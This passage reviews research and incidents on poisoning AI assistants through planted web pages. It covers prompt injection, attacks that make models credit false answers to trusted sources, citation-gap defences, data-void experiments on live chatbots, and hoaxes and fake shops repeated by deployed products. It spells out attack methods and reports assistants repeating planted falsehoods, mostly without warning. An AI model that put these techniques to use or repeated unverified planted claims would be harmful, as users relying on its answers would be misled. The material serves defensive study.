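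The web experiments support the objection. In SIREN, false claims about a business worked far more often than instructions to recommend it. In FORGE, the altered pages misled every model to some extent without any added instructions.

Some injections also depend on false claims. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email that asked an assistant to send an employee's details to an outside address. The email stated that the assistant already had full authorisation, and the attack worked half the time in tests. OpenAI writes that, for a filter that screens incoming text, spotting such an attack "becomes the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation".

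OpenAI therefore tries to limit the damage a deceived agent can do. For example, ChatGPT may block an attempt to send private information to a third party or ask the user to confirm it. These controls suit agents that act on their own but offer little protection in decision support, where a slanted recommendation can cause harm when the reader acts on it, without the system sending anything to anyone.

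The defences are still useful despite this objection. An attacker who can no longer give the assistant instructions loses the most direct way to suppress a rival's page or plant a note in the assistant's memory. The attacker can still make claims about the water filter, but someone with a water-testing kit can check them.

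## Experiments on whether the cited source produced the answer

An attacker who cannot give an assistant orders can still try to control which document it cites for a false claim. A homeowner would probably discount made-up test results on a filter maker's own website, but might believe them if the assistant credited them to a public laboratory. Such a displaced citation can also happen by accident. In one case, an agent credited planted praise for Sol Azteca, an invented restaurant, to the websites of two real restaurants.

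### How a model chooses whether to cite

A model usually generates citation markers the same way it generates words, so a marker may not identify the document that shaped the claim. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to find out what makes a citation likely.

Researchers asked a model simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an unrelated document. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. Copying the state at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. That state apparently recorded that the same name had appeared in the document. The state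 at the answer, "Kampala", was not among those with the largest effect.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that whether the model cites depends largely on matching names, and that this process can run in parallel with producing the answer. The second conclusion is less certain because they did not trace how the model produced the answer. They also studied only one model, mostly with a single document at a time.

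Labels can affect citations too. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) told three models whether a person or a language model had written each document. The labels alone changed the quality of citations by 3% to 18%, and all three models favoured documents labelled as human-written. In one test, a language model had written the document with the answer and people had written the others. Swapping the true labels raised the share of Mistral's citations that were correct from 42% to 53%, but the share of correct answers barely changed (73.0% to 73.8%).

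### Citations for remembered answers

Wallat and colleagues suggest two tests of whether a citation is faithful, meaning that the cited document both supports the statement and helped cause it. If the citation is faithful, adding irrelevant material should not change it, and changing the relevant facts in the cited document should change the answer or the evidence for it.

Khan and Bhuyan used the first test by copying four words of an answer into another passage. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The researchers acknowledge that such cases can be read another way, because the cartoon passage now contained the words and they had told the model to answer only from the passages.

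They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original model, and the third did so slightly more often. The rewards didn't depend on the citations, so training didn't penalize misplaced ones.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used the second test. They took a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one, and asked the question again. If a model repeated the original figure, it must have come from the model's training. Across six open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the researchers could classify. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of these claims, about as often as to claims taken from the passages. For example, one model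 dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1977 and cited three passages, although the date in those passages had been changed to 1952.

These rates depend on how believable the false figure is. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the false dates were off by two to five years, and 16.3% of the time when they were off by more than a century. Some of those answers from memory were reasonable, because a date that far off is implausible.

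### A wrong answer credited to a trusted document

In CiteShade, Guo tested whether an attacker could exploit this loose link between answers and citations. Guo used 100 questions each from MultiModalQA and HotpotQA, two quiz sets whose questions require facts from several sources. For each question, the model received two sources with genuine evidence for the correct answer and a third that the attacker controlled. The attacker wanted the model to give a particular wrong answer and credit it to one of the two genuine sources. For one question about an actor, the correct answer was Ryan Phillippe and the attacker wanted Colin Farrell.

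An attack on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, raised the share of MultiModalQA answers containing the attacker's wrong answer from 1% to 68%, even though the correct evidence was still present and the attacker's text contained no instructions. Without an attack, the model answered only 46% of the questions correctly. The attack was much less effective at controlling which source the model cited. The model gave the wrong answer and cited the attacker's chosen document for only 13% of the questions.

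The table shows the results of the same attack on six open-weights models. The second column shows how often each model cited the trusted document before the attack. All columns but the last are for MultiModalQA.

| Model | Cited the document, no attack | Gave the attacker's answer | Displaced citation | Displaced citation, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 1% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 25% | 68% | 13% | 23% |
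| Gemma-4-E4B | 36% | 85% | 64% | 49% |
| Phi-4-mini | 41% | 88% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60% | 80% | 9% | 19% |
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% | 30% | 38% |

Guo concludes that models more prone to cite were more exposed. The clearest support is Qwen2-VL-2B, which almost never cited anything and so had almost no citations to displace. Among the other five models, the pattern is weak. Qwen3-8B often cited the trusted document before the attack but had the lowest rate of displaced citations, while Gemma had the highest rate even though it had cited the trusted document only moderately often. Gemma was also the model most inclined to follow instructions. When the attacker's text included instructions on what to answer and cite, Gemma's displacement rate reached 84%, the highest in the study.

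Large commercial assistants may behave differently from these small models, and each percentage is based on only 100 questions. The attacker's text was also always one of the three sources. In a separate test with about 500 documents, a search returned it in the top five 97% of the time, but it would face much more competition on the open web. Like PoisonedRAG, the study used quiz questions and had no human readers, so it can't show whether the trusted citation made people believe the wrong answer.

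### Influence by deletion and the causal citation gap

To find out which source produced an answer, Guo removes one source at a time and measures how far the probabilities of the possible answers shift:

influence of source i = KL( p(answer | question, all sources) ‖ p(answer | question, all sources except i) )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. For each token of the answer except the citation markers, Guo takes each possible outcome's probability with all the sources present, multiplies it by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to the outcome's probability after the deletion, and adds up the results.

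Suppose a homeowner's assistant has three sources: the filter maker's page, a public laboratory's report that doesn't cover this filter, and a buying guide. With all three, there is a 90% chance that it says the filter removes lead and a 10% chance that it says the opposite. Without the maker's page, the chances are 7% and 93%. The influence of the maker's page is

0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.07) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.93) ≈ 2.1

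Suppose that the same calculation gives 0.1 for the laboratory report and 0.3 for the buying guide, and that the assistant cites the laboratory report. The causal citation gap compares the cited source with the most influential one:

gap = largest influence − influence of the cited source = 2.1 − 0.1 = 2.0

A gap of zero means the cited source had the most influence. Here the gap is large because the assistant took its claim from the maker's page but credited the laboratory.

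This test found that the attacker's source had the most influence in only five of the 13 displaced citations from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Guo therefore treats 5%, not 13%, as the main estimate. In seven others, the cited document had the most influence, and Guo counts those citations as honest. A reader would probably disagree, because the cited document contained no evidence for the wrong answer.

The disagreement arises because the formula counts every shift in the answer's probabilities, so a genuine document can score highly by shaping the wording around a false claim. Guo also used a narrower measure that tracks only the probability of the wrong answer. In tests of five simpler attack texts, with 20 successful cases each, the attacker's source ranked first every time.

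### Support and fluency checks

A support check should catch a displaced citation, since the cited document doesn't contain the claim. Guo had a separate language model perform this check, and it rejected 11 of the 13. But it also rejected 29 of 49 answers with citations when there was no attack, which is too many for practical use. Some of those rejections may have been correct, since the answering model was often wrong even without an attack. Many of the mistaken rejections involved sentences that only identified where information came from and so contained no claim to check.

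Guo argues that such checks have a deeper flaw, because reading the cited document cannot show which source produced the answer. That is true, but an operator who only wants to block unsupported claims doesn't need to know the source. A more accurate checker could stop most displaced citations without identifying the attacker's page.

Better checkers are certainly possible. Abbas and colleagues tested classifiers that judge whether one text implies another, and these did no better than chance at telling remembered claims from retrieved ones. They attribute this to a model that answers from memory citing a passage that agrees with its answer. But the passages in their own test did not agree with the remembered claims. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 remembered figures appeared in the passage cited for it, so a careful reader could have spotted the mismatch that the classifier missed. In ordinary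 use the passage would often agree, and then reading it would not show that the answer came from memory.

Fluency checks failed to catch the most effective attack text because its perplexity of 14.7 was within the normal range for Guo's collection, where ordinary text averaged 10.3. A filter would catch only the cruder attack texts, which scored between 23 and 183.

### The counterfactual defence

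Guo's defence calculates the causal citation gap for each answer. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the system removes the most influential source and answers again. The threshold is set so that about 95% of answers pass when there is no attack. It was zero for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

The defence caught 6 of the 13 displaced citations and wrongly flagged about 15% of answers with citations. Displaced citations fell from 13% of answers to 7%. Against text with explicit instructions, it caught 10 of 13 and wrongly flagged about 6%, and displaced citations fell from 13% to 3%. Accuracy without an attack stayed at 46%.

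The defence worked much less well on models that cite more. Their gaps were often large even without an attack, so a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms caught nothing, while a threshold of zero gave false-alarm rates of 28% to 45%. Guo acknowledges that the defence "helps most where it is needed least". An attacker who knew about the defence also did better. Displaced citations then appeared in 21% of answers without the defence and 12% with it, which is almost as high as the 13% that the original attack achieved without the defence.

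Deletion tests are less informative when the model remembers the answer, because removing a document then changes little. Abbas and colleagues found that leaving out passages one at a time distinguished a remembered claim from a retrieved one only 54% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Deletion can also miss the cause when two documents make the same claim. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about a television release date, where one retrieved text instructs the model to give a certain date and another states the same date as a fact. If only one text is removed, the other can still produce that answer, so neither seems to matter. An attacker could exploit this by planting several documents that repeat the same claim.

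The Shapley value handles this case better because it averages a document's effect over every possible order of adding the documents. Suppose either of two planted pages alone raises the chance of a false answer from 10% to 90%, and adding the other has no further effect. Each page adds 80 percentage points when it comes before the other and none when it comes after, so each scores 40. Scoring each page by deleting it alone would give both zero.

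Trying many combinations of texts takes far more computation. Wang and colleagues reduce the work by scoring groups of texts, keeping the highest-scoring groups and splitting them until single texts remain. Guo reports that their method takes minutes per answer, which is reasonable for an investigation but too slow for a live assistant.

Even simple deletion takes more runs of the model as sources accumulate. Guo's defence needs four runs for three sources and would need 201 for 200. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that a system can estimate the effect of every deletion with a number of runs that depends on the accuracy required, not the length of the prompt. Their proof assumes that the model's output changes smoothly as parts of the prompt fade out, and so far they have tried the method only on a small task with a one-billion-parameter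 model.

### When the false document gets the credit

If the homeowner's assistant had cited the maker's page, the gap would have been 2.1 − 2.1 = 0. Both the defence and a support check would have passed the answer. The citation would have been faithful by Wallat and colleagues' definition.

Abbas and colleagues produced many citations like this by altering passages. When they changed the date in passages about the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967, and cited the altered text. The largest model they tested, Qwen2.5-14B, repeated the false figure but flagged it as doubtful in about a quarter of cases, while the smaller models almost never did. It could do so because it had learned the real figure in training, which would be unlikely for an obscure water filter.

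Once somebody discovers that an answer is wrong, deletion can still help identify the document responsible. Wang and colleagues report that TracLLM found 89% of the texts that PoisonedRAG had planted for questions from Natural Questions. An operator could then remove those texts before they misled anyone else.

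## A field experiment with planted pages on live chatbots

The laboratory studies leave open whether a page that somebody puts online would reach a live assistant's answers. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested this at New York University Abu Dhabi in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*. They published 56 pages of made-up claims on the public web about data voids, subjects on which almost nothing else existed online, then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Planted material appeared in 31% of the responses.

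### Data voids in web search

Michael Golebiewski, a manager at Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void" in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas town of about 500 people. The first page of search results for the town consisted mostly of listings that weather and property websites generate automatically for every town. Anyone could have added their own pages to those results by using the town's name and doing a little search optimization. Those pages would have reached most searchers, since fewer than 3% of Bing searches led to the second page.

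A data void does little harm until people start to search for the term. In November 2017, a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a Texas town that few people had looked up before. Before reliable reports existed, people on Twitter and Reddit tried to link the town's name with the left-wing movement Antifa, and within hours they had influenced the first page of search results.

According to Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids*, designers at the time built search engines to return results, never to report that too little information existed. Guerra and colleagues argue that chatbots make this worse. Someone reading a results page can see that it lists only blogs and fringe forums, but a chatbot turns the same material into a fluent answer.

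An expanded version of Golebiewski and boyd's *Data Voids* lists five kinds of void. Guerra and colleagues treated each as a method an attacker could use.

| Kind of void | How it arises | A topic from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | Searches jump before reliable coverage exists | Why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red |
| Strategic new term | Manipulators invent a term and write the pages about it | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones", places without sensors or tracking |
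| Outdated term | Writers drop a term while people still search for it | "Heart balm actions", an old type of lawsuit, recast as claims for pregnant women's emotional security |
| Fragmented concept | An alternative name leads searchers away from the main body of information | "Dual proof login shielding" for two-factor authentication |
| Problematic query | Few good sources address a loaded question | Governments using 5G towers to move people to rural areas |

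The brand name of an obscure water filter is much like a strategic new term, because the maker coins it and may write most of the text about it.

### The planted pages

The researchers drafted 90 topics and asked ChatGPT about each one. They kept 56, choosing topics on which its web search found little or nothing, except that for fragmented concepts they expected it to find the original concept. ChatGPT then wrote one professional-looking page of 700 to 1,000 words per topic. Each page contained distinctive false details, such as a "Prof. Benji Nato" who had studied the colour of aircraft, so an answer that repeated one must have drawn on that page.

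The pages had three levels of visibility. The researchers put 20 on a website more than six years old, which Google indexed automatically. They put another 21 on new sites at GitHub Pages, a web hosting service, and submitted these to Google by hand. They also put the last 15 on new GitHub Pages sites, but left search engines to find them.

Guerra and colleagues chose the features for their optimized pages by examining which pages ChatGPT retrieved and cited for 282 difficult search questions. Accurate technical terms, statistics and citations in a page were associated with ChatGPT both retrieving and citing it. Safety advice was associated with being retrieved, and an early summary with being cited. Forty-six of the planted pages had all five features and ten had none.

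The researchers wrote a neutral, an excited and a sceptical version of each question. The neutral question about the air show was, "Why are so many small aircraft painted all red?" They put all three versions for each of the 56 topics to three products and collected the 504 responses on a single day, 25 days after the pages went up.

They also tried to avoid harming anyone who came across the pages. They invented all the people and organisations, gave no medical advice that a reader could act on, and tied the news topics to trade shows and conferences instead of crises. The one exception was a nonsensical claim about acrylic nails, which they tied to coverage of the Epstein case. They did not promote the pages and took them offline afterwards.

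### Cited, used and listed

Guerra and colleagues counted three outcomes as successes for the attacker. A response *cited* the page if it included the planted content and a link to the page. It *used* the page if it included the content without a link, and *listed* it if the link appeared among the sources but the content was not in the text. Of 504 responses, 144 cited the page, 5 used it and 7 listed it, for a total of 156 successes (31%).

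This count includes responses that warned the reader about the page. It may also include responses that repeated no false claims, because pages about fragmented concepts described real things under odd names. For example, a response that cited the "dual proof login" page could have described two-factor authentication accurately.

### Where the page was hosted

Visibility had the largest effect. The table shows the share of responses in which planted material appeared.

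| Visibility | Gemini | ChatGPT | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (20 pages) | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| Medium (21 pages) | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| Low (15 pages) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The overall rate of 31% depends partly on how many pages the researchers assigned to each visibility level. Without the low-visibility pages, the rate is 42.3% (156 of 369).

Guerra and colleagues conclude that visibility is costly because old websites are scarce and expensive. But the medium- and low-visibility pages were on the same kind of new site, and the main difference was that someone had submitted the medium ones to Google. That small step may explain the rise from 0% to 29%, although the two groups of pages covered different topics.

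Some topics were much easier to exploit than others. Of the 41 pages with medium or high visibility, 33 appeared in at least one of their nine responses. A page about green jackets at an AI summit appeared in all nine, while the page about 5G towers never appeared, despite its high visibility. The nine responses about a page tend to have the same outcome, so the effective sample size is closer to 56 than to 504. By a rough calculation from the page-by-page results, the 95% interval for the overall rate is 22% to 40%.

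Planted material appeared in 49% of responses to breaking-news questions, 33% for new terms, 29% for outdated terms, 27% for fragmented concepts and 19% for problematic queries. Only breaking news and problematic queries differed reliably from the average. The pages had been online for 25 days, so the breaking-news result is weak evidence of what happens in the first hours after a real event.

### Optimization, product and tone

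To separate these influences, Guerra and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which models the odds of success (the chance that planted material appears divided by the chance that it doesn't):

log(odds) = b₀ + strategy + visibility + features + product + tone + subject + u

The term u varies by page to allow for some pages being easier to surface than others. This keeps the model from treating nine responses about one page as nine independent tests.

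The optimization features made no detectable difference. A page with all five had an estimated 0.8 times the odds of a page with none (95% interval 0.5 to 1.4). Features that help elsewhere may have had little effect here because a page in a void has few competitors. The comparison group had only ten pages, so a moderate effect in either direction remains possible.

Planted material appeared at similar average rates across products, in 33% of Gemini's responses and 30% of both ChatGPT's and Sonar Pro's. But the table shows large differences that don't appear in these averages, and the regression has no term for combinations of product and visibility. Gemini was the most exposed product for pages on the old website and the least exposed for pages on new sites. Gemini searches through Google, and the researchers had connected the old website to Google's indexing service, which may explain part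 of the gap.

Planted material appeared in 34% of answers to excited questions, 31% of answers to neutral ones and 28% of answers to sceptical ones. The odds for sceptical questions were 0.77 times the average across the three tones, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.06, so the drop could be due to chance. Further tests ruled out any product or tone doubling or halving the odds relative to its group's average. Smaller effects remain possible. The researchers caution that such estimates can depend on how the uncertainty is calculated, and they used a fast approximation of a kind that often makes intervals too narrow.

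They also tried two other ways of asking. Adding two phrases from the planted page to the neutral question raised the success rate from 31% to 39%, with increases for all three products. This wording simulates a case where a manipulator has taught people what to search for. Telling the chatbot that the topic was emerging and that it should look for newer discussions raised the rate only to 34%, with no change for ChatGPT.

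### How often the chatbots warned the reader

A chatbot often can't verify an obscure claim, but it can say that the claim appears on only one unfamiliar page. Guerra and colleagues therefore measured how often chatbots flagged planted content in the 149 responses that cited or used it. They left out the seven responses that only listed a planted page, because those contained no planted content to warn about.

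The study used a generous standard, counting any caveat near the source as a flag, such as a statement that the claim was unconfirmed, that the source was not official, or that mainstream outlets did not support it. ChatGPT sorted the responses, and one of the researchers checked its decisions. Of the 149 responses, 40 (26.8%) carried a flag, and the other 109 repeated the planted content without expressing any doubt.

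| Tone of question | Cited or used planted content | Flagged | Unflagged, as a share of all 168 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50 | 8 (16%) | 25% |
| Excited | 55 | 14 (25%) | 24% |
| Sceptical | 44 | 18 (41%) | 15% |

People who asked neutrally were the least likely to get a warning. With Gemini, only one of 18 responses to neutral questions included one. Across all tones, Gemini flagged 18% of its responses that contained planted content, compared with 31% for Sonar Pro and 33% for ChatGPT.

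Guerra and colleagues write that users could not reliably protect themselves by being sceptical. That is fair as a statement about whether the planted page appears, since sceptical questions made this only slightly less likely. But those questions also led to many more warnings, so planted content appeared without a warning in 15% of responses instead of 25% (last column of the table). It would therefore help a homeowner to ask whether there is good evidence that a filter removes lead, though this is far from a full defence.

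Google's ordinary search results carried warnings much less often. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found that Google showed a banner about low-quality results for only about 0.3% of the data voids the study identified. The figures are not directly comparable, because a banner covers a whole page of results and the study used different searches. Neither study tested whether readers heed the warnings, and labels had little effect in Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment.

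### What a live test adds

Unlike in FORGE and SIREN, a search system had to find the planted page, rank it above competing pages and pass it to the model, which then had to use it. The 31% covers all these steps, so it does not show where the other attempts failed. In those cases, the page may never have reached the model, or the model may have read it and ignored it.

A second live test suggests that an attacker doesn't need an old website. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published three posts on each of ten harmless invented topics, using public platforms that AI search products often cite. They then questioned ten products every day for a week. The products cited a planted post in 32.4% of 2,100 responses and repeated one of its distinctive details in 28.8%. The similarity to the Abu Dhabi figure is partly coincidental, since the products,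 languages and number of posts all differed.

Hosting also mattered in this test, since 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site drew no citations within a week in a separate comparison. But 15 of the 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues examined had only low or medium barriers to registering and posting. Citations also rose with the number of posts, from 24 with one post to 128 with 20, although each number of posts was tested on a different topic. The Abu Dhabi experiment used one page per topic, so it may understate what a coordinated campaign could do. Deleting the pages may not stop the citations immediately, because the Chinese chatbot Doubao still cited some posts in the days after Liu and colleagues deleted them.

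### Limits of the experiment

Every question in the Abu Dhabi experiment already contained the attacker's chosen term or claim. Guerra and colleagues assume that somebody has prompted the user to look it up, for example in a parents' forum. This is a reasonable assumption for a product, since a homeowner who sees a filter in a shop will type its name. But the experiment doesn't show how often a planted page would come up if the homeowner instead asked which filters remove lead.

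It also provides little evidence about subjects with plenty of coverage. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test of known falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia in which chatbots mostly debunked the claims. Liu and colleagues saw a similar difference. After a product first cited one of their posts, it cited them in 63% of later responses about an invented concept, but in only 19% of those about an already widely discussed matter of opinion.

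The experiment tested free versions of the products, and the results come from one day. The researchers used ChatGPT-5.2 through its free website, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Sonar Pro through their APIs after checking that these matched the public versions. Although the researchers had waited for the outcomes to settle, 14% to 18% of topics, depending on the product, still changed status between the last two daily runs. Paid or newer versions may search more widely or warn more often.

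The ethical safeguards also kept both live tests from covering many of the most important choices. Liu and colleagues excluded health and finance, and Guerra and colleagues avoided recommending drugs. Chatbots may be more careful with such questions. No one outside the research team read the answers. A page about a fictional hair tool that supposedly cured headaches appeared in eight of its nine responses, but the experiment did not measure whether a reader would have believed the page or tried to buy the tool.

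## Incidents and audits of deployed systems

People outside research teams also publish false material that AI products then repeat. The evidence comes from incidents, where somebody noticed and reported a wrong answer, and from audits, where an organisation asked several products a fixed set of questions and counted the bad answers.

An incident shows that a product can fail in a certain way, but not how often. A screenshot of a wrong answer looks the same whether the product fails once in ten attempts or once in ten thousand, and failed hoaxes seldom make the news.

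### The hot-dog championship

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published a page on his own website ranking technology journalists as hot-dog eaters. He explains in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that a search-optimization expert had told him a single blog post could change chatbots' answers. He ranked himself first, ahead of real reporters who had given permission and others he had made up. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the page credited him with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the fictional 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International.

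Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews above its search results were repeating the page almost word for word. ChatGPT also repeated the page's ranking, but Anthropic's Claude did not. Gizmodo could not tell whether Claude had classed the page as a weak source or was slower to pick it up. Hardly anybody had searched for the subject before, which made it a data void.

Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. When Gizmodo later tried the question, Google's AI Overview answered that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT first offered a hypothetical ranking of other well-known reporters. After more prompting, it traced the story to a single misleading source and linked to Germain's page.

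Gizmodo took this to mean that the companies had caught on, but by then several outlets had written about the hoax, so an ordinary search would also have turned up pages exposing it. A dishonest page about a water filter is unlikely to get that much attention. Another of Germain's fake pages, about traffic police who are good at hula-hooping, still worked when his Scientific American interviewer searched for it during the interview. Google's AI Overview described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, who doesn't exist, directing traffic with hoops.

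Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, then published her own page claiming the hot-dog title, but the AI tool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his claim had appeared in several blog posts and in his BBC article, where he said it was false. If he is right, debunking the hoax made it harder for a rival to displace. This is one of the few failed attempts on record, and we probably know about it only because Germain's hoax became famous.

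### The false report of President Trump's death

In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a false claim that President Trump had caught rabies from Vice President Vance and that both men had died of it. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, links the story to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum where people write false stories for AI models to pick up. Gray (2026) reports in *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* that the forum started in January and had 46,000 followers by August.

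According to Antipov's *Вэнс укусил Трампа и заразил его бешенством* (2026), forum members posted fake tributes and doctored screenshots, and wrote comments as if they were discussing a real tragedy. WKNA 49, a website posing as a local news outlet, then published the story. Jezebel's *Pranksters Successfully Trick DuckDuckGo's AI Into Telling People Trump Died of Rabies* (2026) reports that the site appears to run largely on AI and had taken its story from the forum. This was copied corroboration, because the forum posts and the news article looked like two sources but had one origin.

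DuckDuckGo's answer cited the article on the fake WKNA 49 site and an unrelated ABC News report, according to the AI Incident Database's *DuckDuckGo* entry. A reader who opened the WKNA 49 link would have found the story confirmed, and one who only glanced at the source names would have seen a national broadcaster. Checking whether each source supported the answer would have ruled out the ABC News citation but not the WKNA 49 one.

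DuckDuckGo said that its Search Assist feature had been "deliberately tricked", corrected the answer and planned further updates. Brave's AI search feature had repeated the claim that Vance was dead. According to Antipov, a Brave spokesperson replied that no search engine, with or without AI, is an oracle of truth and that users should check sources themselves. Checking would have helped here, since any established news site would have shown that both men were alive, but it helps much less when no established outlet covers the subject.

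The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026) calls the case data poisoning, a term that often means tampering with a model's training data. Poisoned search results are a more likely cause, because the answer cited a web page about a death that had supposedly happened less than three weeks earlier. Dellinger partly excuses DuckDuckGo because it uses other companies' models, including small ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral. But these models base their answers on search results, so a better model would fix only part of the problem.

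The rabies story was a joke, but its writers wanted AI systems to repeat it, which makes it deliberate poisoning. Satire can also mislead a system without any such intention. Google's AI Overviews once advised people to eat at least one small rock a day and attributed the advice to geologists at Berkeley. The advice came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper whose human readers would probably recognize the joke.

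### Promotion by companies and governments

Germain's hoax imitated what companies already do, and Gizmodo lists several of his commercial examples. A brand of cannabis gummies got AI answers to falsely describe its products as "free from side effects". Answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting the top-ranked firms. Germain also told Scientific American that AI answers about a medical product had relied on a fake study published by a company.

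These examples differ in how dishonest they are. A company that ranks itself first on its own website is advertising, and a reader who sees the address can discount the ranking. Germain recalls a study in which ChatGPT cited such a page for about 44% of questions about the best product in a category. Publishing a fake study is fabrication and is much harder for readers to spot. The fake-review trade that Chinese television exposed in March 2026, which prompted FORGE, is also fabrication.

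Governments have also paid for material aimed at chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a website that presented itself as the work of an American think tank. In nine days, the site published about a hundred unsigned reports totaling more than half a million words. Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, a foreign-policy think tank, found that an advertising firm had built the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

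The figures measure how much the site published, not how often a chatbot repeated it. The case also shows why partisanship and falsehood need separate tests. A one-sided report may contain no false statements, yet a reader who sees it cited as independent research will give it too much weight. Checking individual facts would miss this deception, because the reader is misled about where the argument came from.

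### Fake shops in shopping answers

Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, ran the largest of the shopping audits in September 2026. Its staff asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands, from small labels to Lululemon and Birkenstock, and whether the brands had regional websites. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that a risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

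Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in two rounds and that about 9% of them contained a risky site. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned against it. Roughly 5% of all the answers therefore recommended a risky site (0.09 × 0.57).

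ChatGPT gave most of the warnings. It warned the shopper in 24% of its answers that contained a risky site. If each product supplied a third of the answers, that is about 43 warnings in about 180 such answers. All three products together gave about 55 warnings, which leaves about 12 for Perplexity and Gemini combined, or roughly 3% of their answers with risky sites.

Podqi counted three kinds of site as risky: shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits, and abandoned web addresses. The first two involve dishonest sellers, but the results don't show that these sellers were trying to influence AI systems. They may have built the sites to catch people using ordinary search. An abandoned address may deceive nobody today, but a fraudster could buy it later, and an old chatbot answer would then lead to a working fake shop.

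Some of the errors did not require a dishonest seller. The chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none, and questions about regional sites and international shipping produced risky addresses 16% of the time. The right answer may be that no local shop exists, but few web pages would include that information. Perplexity called one unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. Similarly, models in FORGE resisted invented brands better when they had knowledge of the real competitors.

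The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% in the first round to 7% in the second. With only two rounds in one month, it is hard to know whether the products improved or the results merely varied. Google and OpenAI said they were still working on accuracy and on protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and acknowledged that no system is perfectly accurate.

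Podqi has a commercial interest in these results. Comcast's *Inside the AI Engine Taking on the Global Infringement Explosion* describes Podqi's product as an AI platform that continuously scans marketplaces and social platforms for infringing goods, and brands that fear fake shops in chatbot answers are likely customers. The figures could still be accurate, but Podqi chose the questions, decided what counted as risky, and included answers that warned the shopper in its headline rates.

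The security company Netcraft found a much lower rate with a narrower test. For *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries*, it asked four AI products about the login pages of some of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of 2,905 responses, or about 49. Large companies have well-established login pages that are easy to find by search, and Netcraft counted only malicious links, whereas Podqi also counted abandoned addresses. Netcraft has an interest in the subject too, and its report advises brands to monitor for scams that use GEO.

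### Evidence of harm to a person

The fake shops are the closest thing to evidence that a poisoned answer harmed someone. In June 2026, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT was linking to copies of two British retailers' websites, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm. *ChatGPT shopping results hijacked by cloned retail websites* (Shah, 2026) reports that the copies advertised discounts of up to 80%, took buyers' payment details and delivered nothing. Anna Jones of Ask Silver suggested that someone might have deliberately poisoned ChatGPT's sources, but this was a guess.

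Anyone who followed such a link and paid would have lost money. To show that the chatbot contributed, an investigator would have to find a buyer who reached the shop through an AI answer. Podqi's audit cannot identify such a buyer because its staff asked prepared questions and bought nothing. Antipov notes that the results don't show how many people followed the links or lost money.

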